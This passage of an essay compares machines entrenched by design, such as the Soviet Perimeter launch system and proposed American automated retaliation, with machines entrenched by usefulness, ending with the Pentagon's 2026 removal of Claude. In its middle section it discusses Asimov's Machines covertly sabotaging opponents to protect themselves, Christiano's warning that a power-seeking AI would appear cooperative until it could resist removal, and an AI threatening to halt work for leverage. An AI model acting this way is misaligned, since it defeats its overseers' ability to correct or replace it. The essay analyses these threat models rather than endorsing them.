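Researchers have begun to look for this process in how individuals use AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it "enfeeblement". Each decision to rely on a machine makes it slightly harder to act without one, and people whose skills have faded rely on the machine more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the effect named in its title and presents it as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on chatbots described losing abilities and confidence, and one said they asked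 the AI for help before thinking about a problem. These accounts are self-reports, which may overstate or understate the losses.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions and then appeared to follow them word for word. In user feedback, conversations that could disempower someone became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain.

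These findings support one step in the argument, that individuals lose skills. Someone who is out of practice can usually relearn, especially if others still know how. The findings provide little evidence about whether a hospital or a tax office could go back to working without AI, which depends on its staff, its records and the rules it has to apply. Nobody has yet tested this by asking a large organisation to work without AI for a month.

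### Changing suppliers

People often replace useful machines. Airlines change their booking systems, and railways replaced steam engines with diesel ones. Competing suppliers want each other's customers and will help them move. The pensions office could buy a second computer, run it beside the first for six months to check that the results agree, and then switch off the first without pensioners noticing. If competition always works like this, people keep a machine only while it is the best one available, and nobody needs to worry about being stuck with it.

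The objection is correct about any particular machine. If the pensions computer underpays widows because of a fault that competing computers don't have, the minister only needs to change suppliers. But the office would still depend on computers, however often it replaced them, and might never be able to return to clerks. Butler's scholar saw this when he wrote that machines reward people for replacing them with better ones.

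Dependence on the machines matters if all the available ones have the same fault, or if people want to take back the decision itself. Christiano warned of a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems go wrong together. He doubted that people could withstand one without a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence beforehand. Rival suppliers are little help if they all trained their systems the same way.

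Competition also helps to eliminate human backups. Suppose ten insurance companies each spend 3 per cent of their income on staff who could take over if the computers failed. If one company dismisses these staff and cuts its prices by 3 per cent, the others have to follow or lose customers. The market still offers ten competing computer systems, but no company can now manage without one. The insurers might all have preferred to keep their staff, and a law requiring them all to do so would remove the advantage of dismissing them first, at least within one country.

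Some parts of a system are also hard to change because everyone has to change them together. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway can buy locomotives from any manufacturer, but if it changes its gauge alone, its trains can no longer run on its neighbours' tracks. The United States did replace more than twenty incompatible gauges with one standard, helped by the Union's victory in the Civil War. Shared systems can change, but usually because a government or a large event forces many owners to act at once.

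### Dependence that a machine seeks

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), machines protect their position because people need them, whereas the pensions computer did nothing to make itself necessary. Four computers called the Machines run the world's economy, one for each region, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small things go wrong. A canal falls two months behind schedule, a steel company produces too much, and a mercury mine does badly.

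Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, believes that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike taking orders from the Machines, is trying to discredit them by ignoring their instructions. He wants to outlaw the group. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are instead acting against the Society. The Machines may not harm humanity or allow it to come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity, and destroying the Machines would be its most likely cause, so their first duty is "to preserve themselves, for us". They have therefore arranged small failures that remove their opponents from influential jobs while hurting them as little as possible.

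According to Calvin, executives cannot thwart the Machine by disobeying it. When an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine records how far and in which direction, then adjusts the next instructions so that his disobedience produces the intended result.

In this argument, people's dependence on the Machines gives the Machines a motive to defend themselves. If people could easily manage without them, destroying them would do little harm, and the rule they follow would give them no reason to resist. Lincoln Ngoma, who governs the Tropics, says his region could do without its Machine, though less well and more slowly. If he is right, his Machine has less reason to defend itself than the others do. Training people to replace the Machines would weaken their motive further, but the Machines might object to the training because it would reduce output and make their removal more likely.

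Calvin admits that she is guessing. The failures would look the same if the Society's members were doing badly because they ignore good advice, which is Byerley's explanation. Christiano foresaw the same difficulty with real AI systems. Systems that seek influence would at first gain it mainly by being useful and looking harmless, just as systems without that aim would. Skynet also won its position by performing well.

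A better time to look for a difference is when people prepare to do without the machine.

| Who brings the dependence about | What happens when users prepare a substitute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | The users have to pay for it but meet no deliberate opposition | The pensions computer |
| People who profit from the machine | Suppliers and their allies lobby against it or make it harder to switch | The loyalists whom Jedlička expects |
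| The machine itself | The machine may obstruct the work, or behave well until it can | The Machines in Asimov's story |

This test can reveal a machine that obstructs its users, but passing it doesn't prove that a machine can be trusted. Christiano warned that if people give more power to systems that seem cooperative, then seeming cooperative becomes the best way to gain power. An AI system that understood this might help train people to replace it while it was still easy to remove, and resist only later. The users would still have gained some trained people in the meantime, so the test is worth running even if they don't trust the result.

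In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers and described two problems with taking it back. People would have no other options, and the system "could clearly stop you". A pension office that depends on a simple computer has only the first problem, which it can solve by slowly rebuilding an alternative while the computer keeps paying pensions. If the workers have aims of their own, rebuilding an alternative may provoke them to act.

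Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines hold the greatest of weapons, complete control of the economy. Their rule prevents them from using it against everybody, because a general stoppage would harm humanity. A machine without such a rule could threaten to stop work unless people met its demands, much as Colossus threatens to fire its missiles. The threat would be as serious as the harm people would suffer without the machine, which they could reduce in advance by keeping another way to get the work done.

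## Would a state build an irrevocable launch system?

A government would have to order an irrevocable launch system, pay for it and switch it on, whereas an office can become dependent on a computer without anybody deciding that it should. Herman Kahn found almost nobody who would do this. The plots of *Colossus* and *Dr. Strangelove* depend on the idea that frightened governments might. The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which built Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to launch its missiles even if its leaders were dead.

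### How Perimeter worked

In the late 1960s a Soviet government commission recommended that the country absorb an American attack before retaliating (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Firing on warning was unattractive because the Soviet Union had no radars abroad and would have detected missiles too late to consider a response. Planners were also confident that many Soviet missiles would survive in their silos.

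A force that waits out an attack can retaliate only if an order reaches it after the explosions, and a strike on Moscow might prevent that. The backup was Perimeter, which West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as "partially automatic". Colonel Valery Yarynich perfected the system, and it went on duty in 1985. The Russian defence ministry gives the date as 1986, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), where NC3 means nuclear command, control and communications. Yarynich later used computer models to show that this command network was more vulnerable than the missiles.

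In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) pieced together how Perimeter worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it. Later work has filled in other steps in its operation.

1. **Activation.** In peacetime the Soviet launch equipment could not physically carry out an order to fire. If the leaders suspected an attack, they could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to act later. This was not itself an order to fire, so Podvig thinks that leaders would have sent it fairly readily.
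2. **Sensors.** The system looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
3. **Contact.** It checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership and the General Staff, the country's highest military body. If it could, the decision stayed with them.
4. **Transfer.** If there had been explosions and nobody answered, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker.
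5. **Launch.** Special rockets took off carrying radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast the order to the surviving missiles, which fired without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence watched a rehearsal on 13 November 1984, when two Soviet missiles took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair learned that the first had transmitted the launch order to the second. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to the first missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it from space to the second, in Kazakhstan. The second missile then launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka.

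Perimeter would launch only if it detected both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders, so a power cut in Moscow alone would not have triggered it, whereas a power cut at NORAD could have launched the missiles in *WarGames*.

### How much it left to people

Blair and Podvig disagree about the role of the officers in the bunker. In Blair's account, a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but the apparatus automatically composed the launch order, added the codes that unlock the missiles and transmitted it. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers had. But he cites Soviet documents showing that a fully automatic mode was only an idea that officials discussed in the 1980s and that the leadership did not support it. He concludes that the system never operated in that mode, and that somebody in the chain of command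 would still have had to assess the situation.

Podvig has better evidence on this point because he could use documents that were not available when Blair wrote. Neither account is complete. Ryabikhin notes that almost no information about the system comes from official sources, and he repeats, as unconfirmed, a claim that artificial intelligence software is central to it.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because even in Blair's version a few people have to act, and they could refuse. Since Perimeter bypassed the missile crews, the officers in the bunker could have stopped the whole launch, whereas a crew that refuses in *WarGames* keeps only its own missiles on the ground.

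| | The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| When it is armed | Always | After the leadership sends the preliminary command |
| What sets it off | Any event on its list, or an attempt to disarm it | Nuclear explosions together with loss of contact with the leadership |
| Who can stop it | Nobody | Leaders who are alive and in contact, and probably the officers in the bunker |
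| What it fires | Buried bombs that make the Earth's surface uninhabitable | Whatever ordinary missiles have survived |

Perimeter's control therefore became irrevocable only when the people who could have revoked it were dead or cut off. Keeping it dormant in peacetime also reduced the risk of an accident. Suppose a system armed all year has a 1 per cent chance of a false trigger. If it were armed for only one ordinary week, the chance would be about 0.02 per cent. The government would arm it in a week of extreme tension, and Blair warned that the risk of an accidental launch clearly rises in a crisis. But even if that week were ten times as dangerous as an ordinary one, the chance would be only about 0.2 per cent. However, RAND treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war.

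### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet government kept Perimeter top secret. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed only in 2011 that it existed, telling a newspaper that it was still on duty.

Unlike the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, Perimeter was useful even if only Soviet leaders knew about it. A leader warned of incoming missiles did not have to fire at once for fear of dying first, because somebody could retaliate after his death. He could wait to see whether anything exploded, as Soviet plans intended. If the Soviets had publicized the system, American planners would have learned which radio stations and rockets to destroy first.

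These reasons are an inference, since there is little documentary evidence. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union never tried to explain any of its retaliation procedures to the United States, and that the Americans might not have believed an explanation. They were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Secrecy made Perimeter less effective as a deterrent, because an American planner who did not know about it could still hope that a strike on Moscow would prevent retaliation. The automatic mode that officials discussed in the 1980s would have removed this hope, because the Soviet Union would have switched it on during a "threatening period" and told the adversary. This proposal is the closest thing in the historical record to the strategists' commitment device. Soviet leaders rejected it, even though they feared decapitation and had most of the necessary equipment.

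The United States dealt with the same danger by giving its officers more authority. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were almost the same as Perimeter's, but in the American system people checked them. The arrangement was also an exception to the formal rule that only the president, the secretary of defense or their successors could give the order.

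### Four false alarms

A system that fires before anything has exploded can be triggered by a mistake in the warning network, and the American and Soviet networks gave at least four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983. A system that waits for explosions is fairly safe from such mistakes.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers, and screens at American command posts showed many incoming missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. The fault recurred three days later.

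On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, there were suspiciously few missiles and the ground radars had not picked them up. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Petrov decided not to report the warning, but Podvig writes that he reported it as a false alarm.

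Soviet procedure makes it uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. Passing the warning on as genuine would have been only the first of several steps towards a launch. The leaders would then have conferred and perhaps issued a preliminary command, but they would normally have waited for explosions before launching, and there would have been none. However, they could technically have launched on the warning alone, and relations with the United States were very tense that autumn.

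Four alarms in under four years is about one a year. If a machine had fired whenever the screens showed an attack, each of the four could have started a nuclear war. At that rate, somebody or something would have to catch 99 of every 100 alarms to keep the yearly risk of a mistaken launch to 1 per cent. The period was unusually bad, so the long-term rate of alarms is probably lower.

Catching false alarms may not require a human being. The American officers compared the screens with the sensors, and a well-designed program could do the same. A programmer could also turn Petrov's other reason into a rule that an attack by only a few missiles is not real. But an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with a few missiles aimed at the command posts. Petrov was useful partly because nobody, including the Americans, could have known in advance what he would find suspicious.

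The designers of the Soviet satellite system took the opposite view. According to Ryabikhin, they had planned a visual channel that would let an operator help judge the warning, but later eliminated it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the program, while an operator had less training and might be upset. They had a point, since not every duty officer would have behaved like Petrov. People also tend to trust computers too much, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer who has seen the system work perfectly for ten years may accept its warning without question, and so add little protection.

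### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force officers, made the best-known case for an automated American system in their 2019 article *America Needs a Dead Hand*. Their main concern was that a president might not have time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. Cold War missiles launched from Soviet soil had left about half an hour, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes. Russia was also building cruise missiles that are hard to detect by radar.

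They considered three other remedies. The United States could put its missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive, but it would have to accept enormous losses before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own weapons so close to Russia and China that those countries also had only minutes to respond, in the hope that everyone would negotiate. They offered an artificial intelligence system as a fourth option, but admitted that the technology often fails and cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars.

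*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the system in more detail. Soon after taking office, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the computer would analyse warning data and remind the president of the response he had chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, the computer itself would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and notify the adversary.

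This is close to the idea that the Soviet leadership rejected in the 1980s, with one important change. Perimeter acted only after nuclear explosions, whereas the American system could act on the detection of incoming weapons. It would therefore be exposed to the kind of false alarm that Petrov caught. (Lowther and McGiffin also describe Perimeter as launching when contact is lost, and leave out the explosions.)

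The proposed system would not be irrevocable, since the president could return it to manual control. In the strategists' game, that option weakens the commitment, though less so when warning times are short, because a president who has six minutes and spends them being hurried into a bunker may not have time to use it.

To guard against errors, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several differently designed algorithms examine the same data. A person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If each of three algorithms mistook harmless data for an attack once in a hundred times, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong together only once in a million times.

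However, the algorithms can all fail together if the data they receive are bad. If that happens once in 10,000 times, it causes a hundred times as many false launches as the algorithms' own errors. In November 1979 the warning computers were processing a simulated attack, and three perfect algorithms reading the same data would all have classified it as real. Checking satellites against radars is a better protection because the two kinds of sensor seldom fail in the same way. The United States already does this, and Lowther and McGiffin would keep it.

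### Is the threat new?

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the weapons Lowther and McGiffin feared had made little difference. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can attack a port but cannot reach the Nebraska headquarters of the American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but this had been true for decades. American missile submarines would still be at sea whatever happened on land.

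O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand a war. An adversary has reason to feed false information to American sensors before a crisis and to destroy them once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. O'Brien asked how a system designed to tolerate the loss of its sensors would do any better than the people it replaced.

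In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that confirmed their suspicions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of *Delegating Destruction*, reports that this bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

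O'Brien proposed cheaper remedies for decapitation, the killing of leaders before they can act. The United States could build more mobile command posts, equip the president's aircraft for in-air refueling, or send its submarines out with sealed letters, as Britain does. These measures protect the people who give orders or let them decide in advance, and none can start a war because of a programming error. They work well against decapitation but do less about an enemy who thinks a surviving president will not retaliate. However, a modest chance of retaliation is usually enough to deter an attack.

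Parts of the 2024 proposal survive these objections. Lowther and McGiffin point out that American presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to make it. Working through possible attacks in advance would help whether or not the system had an automatic mode. O'Brien wanted artificial intelligence to help people sort intelligence and to advise them. The disagreement is over the automatic mode, and Lowther and McGiffin concede that many readers will doubt a president would ever agree to choose his responses beforehand.

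### An invasion of Estonia

Perimeter and the proposed American system were both meant to deter a nuclear attack on the country that owned them. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a government could also invade a neighbour and deter other countries from defending it by connecting its own missiles to a computer that would fire if they did. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people would find such a threat more convincing than an ordinary one.

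In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to fire, while in the other a computer fires automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence have confirmed the order in both versions, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is switched on.

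The researchers preregistered their predictions, filing them before collecting any answers so that they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They then ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on members of the UK Parliament. The table gives the effect of an automated threat compared with a non-automated one.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
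|---|---|---|---|
| Size and date | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
| Versions each person compared | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Higher, but not significantly | Support for defying the threat about 9 points lower |
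| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 per cent) |

In the first sample, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat that Putin controlled. Despite the automated threat, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected it to increase fear of Russia and support for military spending, and to reduce support for nuclear disarmament. It did not significantly change any of these, perhaps because an ordinary nuclear threat had already produced most of the possible effect.

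The second experiment was a harder test because it left out the sentences that said who would make the final decision. Participants could suppose that Putin might override the computer. They still thought Russia was more likely to carry out the automated threat, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The members of Parliament read the same weaker wording.

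The politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat (ten or eleven people out of 117), but oddly they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Their estimate of the risk depended more on whether Putin mentioned nuclear weapons at all. When he only warned NATO to stay away, they put the chance of a nuclear strike at 34.3 per cent, about 4 points lower than for either explicit threat.

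Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The members may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it, and may have preferred to avoid a small chance of something even worse. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them for giving way to a machine. The first explanation fits Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

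A third possibility is that the 9-point effect was due to chance. If there were no real difference, a result this strong would occur about one time in fifty. The researchers compared three answers, so the chance that at least one would look this strong was about 6 per cent, assuming the answers were unrelated. The result deserves some weight, but somebody should repeat the study with more politicians.

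### What a survey can tell a government

The experiment's two versions differed only in automation, so a difference in the answers is probably due to automation. Historical cases do not allow this comparison, because no government has ever made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis.

The survey is much weaker evidence about how people would behave with real missiles pointed at them. A member of Parliament who put the chance of a nuclear strike at 39 per cent and still supported defying Putin would, if weighing the outcomes by their probability, have to think the strike less than about 1.6 times as bad as the defence of Estonia was good (0.61 divided by 0.39). Some may have believed this, but others were probably expressing support for an ally and might have answered differently if their own city had been a target.

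The scenario also removes one of the main obstacles to such a threat, because everyone is told that intelligence agencies have confirmed it. A real government would have to convince its opponents that the computer existed, was switched on and that nobody would override it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat, but suggest that a government might demonstrate the system or publicly stake its reputation on it.

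The survey asked the people being threatened, but a government deciding whether to build the machine would also have to live with the risk of a false alarm and lose control of its most important decision. Schwartz and Horowitz think that leaders may hate to automate that decision, and they recommend that no state do so. Their results do give an ambitious leader one reason to consider it, though they add that the absence of any effect on the politicians' belief makes the incentive "somewhat limited".

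### Promises to keep people in control

By late 2026 the United States, China, Britain and France had made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such promise, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

The defence authorisation act that the US Congress passed in December 2024 similarly states as national policy that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. There is no penalty for ignoring this policy, and a later Congress could change it.

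Whether Lowther and McGiffin's plan would break these promises depends on how the promises are worded. The president would choose every response in advance and personally switch on the automatic mode. They could argue that a human had made the decision, months before the attack. But nobody would have to act when the missiles came, so the plan seems to conflict with the American policy even if it satisfies the agreement with China. Britain's sealed letters are different, because a submarine commander still has to act on them.

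The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to hold each other to it. Verification would be especially hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but a launch computer might look the same whether or not it waits for a person's approval, and a government could change the program after the inspectors left. States would also be unwilling to let rivals examine the software that controls their deterrents.

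Russia's intentions are the hardest to judge. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of its missile forces, has said that Perimeter has been modernised, according to *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a translated news report on the blog Russian Defense Policy. Ryabikhin writes that a newer command system will be able to send orders straight to missile launchers. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also mentioned the possibility of firing on warning. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant to make an attacker uncertain, and thinks the old Soviet reasons for waiting still apply.

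Some critics think the promises address the wrong danger. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) examines what American planners call "left of launch" operations, which would use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they took off. The magazine reports that the United States is increasingly using artificial intelligence to predict launches and find the targets. A president could personally approve each attack, so these operations would not break any promise about human control.

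Better targeting could make a launch by machine more likely, because a government that expects an enemy to find and disable its missiles within minutes has a stronger reason to fire early, or to build a system that will fire without waiting for instructions. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a sudden strike on Moscow. An American promise to keep a person in charge of American missiles does not make Russia or China less afraid of a sudden strike, and better American targeting is likely to make them more afraid.

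## Which machine is harder to remove?

Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic launch system, and there is no good evidence that any government has built one, while organisations install useful computers every day. A sealed launch machine is therefore much less likely to exist than a machine that people merely depend on, but that does not show which would be easier to remove.

### Commitment and usefulness compared

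| | Entrenchment by commitment | Entrenchment through usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, the builders | Usually not |
| When does the removal cost appear? | All at once, when the machine goes into service | Gradually, as people lose the means to do without it |
| Who bears the cost? | Everyone its weapons can harm, in any country | Mostly the users and the people they serve |
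| Must others know about it? | Yes, or it deters nobody | No, and even the users may not know |
| Can removal be gradual? | Not if any tampering sets the machine off | Usually |
| Does the machine need aims of its own? | No | No |

Giving a machine irrevocable control takes a plan, a budget and a starting date, so opponents know whom to argue with and by when. People seldom plan to become dependent on a machine. A manager who leaves a clerk's post empty, for example, is trying to save a salary and isn't thinking about limiting his successors' choices. Suppliers are a partial exception, since a company may make its product hard to replace to keep a customer.

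If somebody tried to disarm the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the explosion would kill people all over the world, almost none of whom had a say in building it. When an office switches off a useful computer, the people who use its services bear most of the loss, so the computer has many defenders, who may know nothing about computers. A doomsday machine has few defenders of this kind. But the foreigners it endangers cannot vote against it, and their governments can only bargain.

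To get the full deterrent effect, a government has to announce its machine, which also alerts critics at home. But an office can become dependent on a machine without announcing anything, and it may discover how dependent it is only when it tries to stop using it.

A machine built as a commitment can sometimes be removed gradually. Cutting the first wire would set off the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, but the owners of the WOPR in *WarGames* could have disconnected its silos one by one when there was no crisis. Gradual removal is normally sensible for a useful machine, because an office that uses one to make payments can bring back manual payments in one county before trying the next.

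Neither machine needs aims, since the buried bombs respond to a list of conditions and the pensions computer does sums. Aims would make both harder to remove, mainly because the machines could notice a slow removal and resist it. Colossus notices the gradual replacement of its warheads, and the Machines in Asimov's story might obstruct people who were training to replace them. A team removing a machine without aims could work slowly without hiding its plans from the machine.

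### The day before activation and the tenth year

The difference in timing matters most in practice. In an invented example, a government has built a sealed launch machine and will switch it on tomorrow. If it cancels today, it loses only the money it has already spent. From tomorrow, any attempt to remove the machine will set off the weapons and do, say, 10,000 units of harm.

The pensions computer saves 10 units a year. The cost of rebuilding the manual office grows by 5 units a year, as clerks leave and the rules become more complicated. Going back would therefore cost half a year's savings after one year and five years' savings after ten. At that rate, the computer would take 2,000 years to become as costly to remove as the launch machine was on its first day. A machine that supplied food or electricity would reach that cost much sooner.

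Even the modest cost of removing the pensions computer can keep a bad machine running. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that does 15 units of harm a year. Switching the computer off would end that harm but lose the 10 units of savings, for a net gain of 5 units a year. That gain would cover the cost of rebuilding the office in one year if the computer is a year old, but would take ten years if it is ten years old. A minister who looks only four years ahead, to the next election, would remove a three-year-old computer but keep a ten-year-old one with the same fault.

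Opponents of the launch machine have to do all their work before it is activated. A day's delay only leaves the government without the machine for one more day, so critics can reasonably ask for another test or another vote. They can also try to stop the activation or insist that the designers include an override. An override added later won't help if the machine treats the engineers installing it as saboteurs.

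Each day that the pensions computer stays in use makes it about 0.014 units harder to go back to manual work, which is too small a change to prompt a review. The office therefore needs a regular scheduled review, such as a yearly report on how long the return would take and who could still do the work by hand.

Keeping a small trained staff would be the most direct remedy, but it can look wasteful. Suppose it costs 2 units a year and stops the rebuilding cost from growing. Over ten years the office pays 20 units to avoid a possible bill of 50, which is worthwhile only if the chance of needing to go back is above 40 per cent. But this calculation undervalues the staff because it leaves out the harm to pensioners. If rebuilding the office from nothing would take months, and the missed payments would do 200 units of harm, the staff protect against a loss of 250 units and are worth paying for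 if the chance is above 8 per cent.

A remedy for one machine does not work on the other. Trained clerks cannot open a sealed launch machine, and the pensions computer already has a working off switch, so adding one would not make it easier to remove.

### Is usefulness the weaker bond?

An owner with enough money and patience can usually give up a useful machine, because it can be switched off without causing an explosion. A committed machine that works as designed can't be safely switched off, so a useful machine seems much easier to remove.

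But a commitment may be weaker than it looks, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. A government could announce that nobody can stop its machine and secretly keep a way to do so. Because a modest chance of retaliation is usually enough to deter an attack, an enemy who strongly suspected this might still hold back. The government would keep most of the deterrent effect and could stop the machine after a false alarm. Officials ordered to build Herman Kahn's doomsday machine would therefore have good reason to secretly include a way to stop it.

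Only a few people can know of a hidden switch, so an attack on the capital might kill them all. They cannot practise using it openly, and a spy who learned of it might disarm the machine just before an attack.

Rival countries can also agree to disconnect both their machines. If each built its machine because it feared the other's, neither then has a reason to keep one. This works only if people can still reach the machines, and the makers of Colossus and Guardian cannot reach theirs.

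A pensions office that depends on a computer cannot remove it with a secret switch or a treaty, as might be done with a computer that controls weapons. Switching it off would not bring back the clerks it replaced, and the office has no enemy to sign a treaty with. The office also relies on the computer in many places at once, and nobody is in charge of all of them.

For the same reason, people can reduce dependence one place at a time. Suppose the pensions service has a hundred offices and decides after ten years to return to manual work. Rebuilding them all at once would cost 50 units and might stop every pension in the country. Rebuilding ten offices a year would cost 72.5 units, or 45% more, because the later offices become more expensive to rebuild with each year of delay. But it would put only a tenth of the pensions at risk at any time, and staff could avoid repeating mistakes made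 at the earlier offices.

So a single machine that people keep because it is useful is easier to remove than the launch machine. This is less clear when a society cannot feed itself without machines. Stopping them all would be a catastrophe, as stopping the launch machine would be, and there would be no hidden override to undo it. People could still slowly reduce their dependence if the machines kept running in the meantime and did not interfere.

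### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Claude, a useful AI language model made by Anthropic, from the American armed forces in a few months. In late 2024 Anthropic had become the first AI company to pass the security checks for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that it was still the only one with models running there in March 2026.

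Claude was mainly used to sort and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military find and rank targets. American forces were using it in the war on Iran, and McNamee, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that they would keep using it until a replacement was ready.

Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

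The dispute was about who could set limits on Claude's use. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars the military and its contractors from using a company's products in defence work. He gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

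The original six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. Her nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced these changes and found that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Some of the delay was therefore ordinary bureaucracy and is weak evidence of how hard Claude is to remove.

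Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, but the work around it was slow. A replacement needed security approval, staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and users had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn worried that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

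Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies buy from one another, so a firm may not know which of its programs rely on Anthropic, and no official could end this kind of dependence by switching off one computer. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), thought it would be hard even to rule out open-source code from Anthropic.

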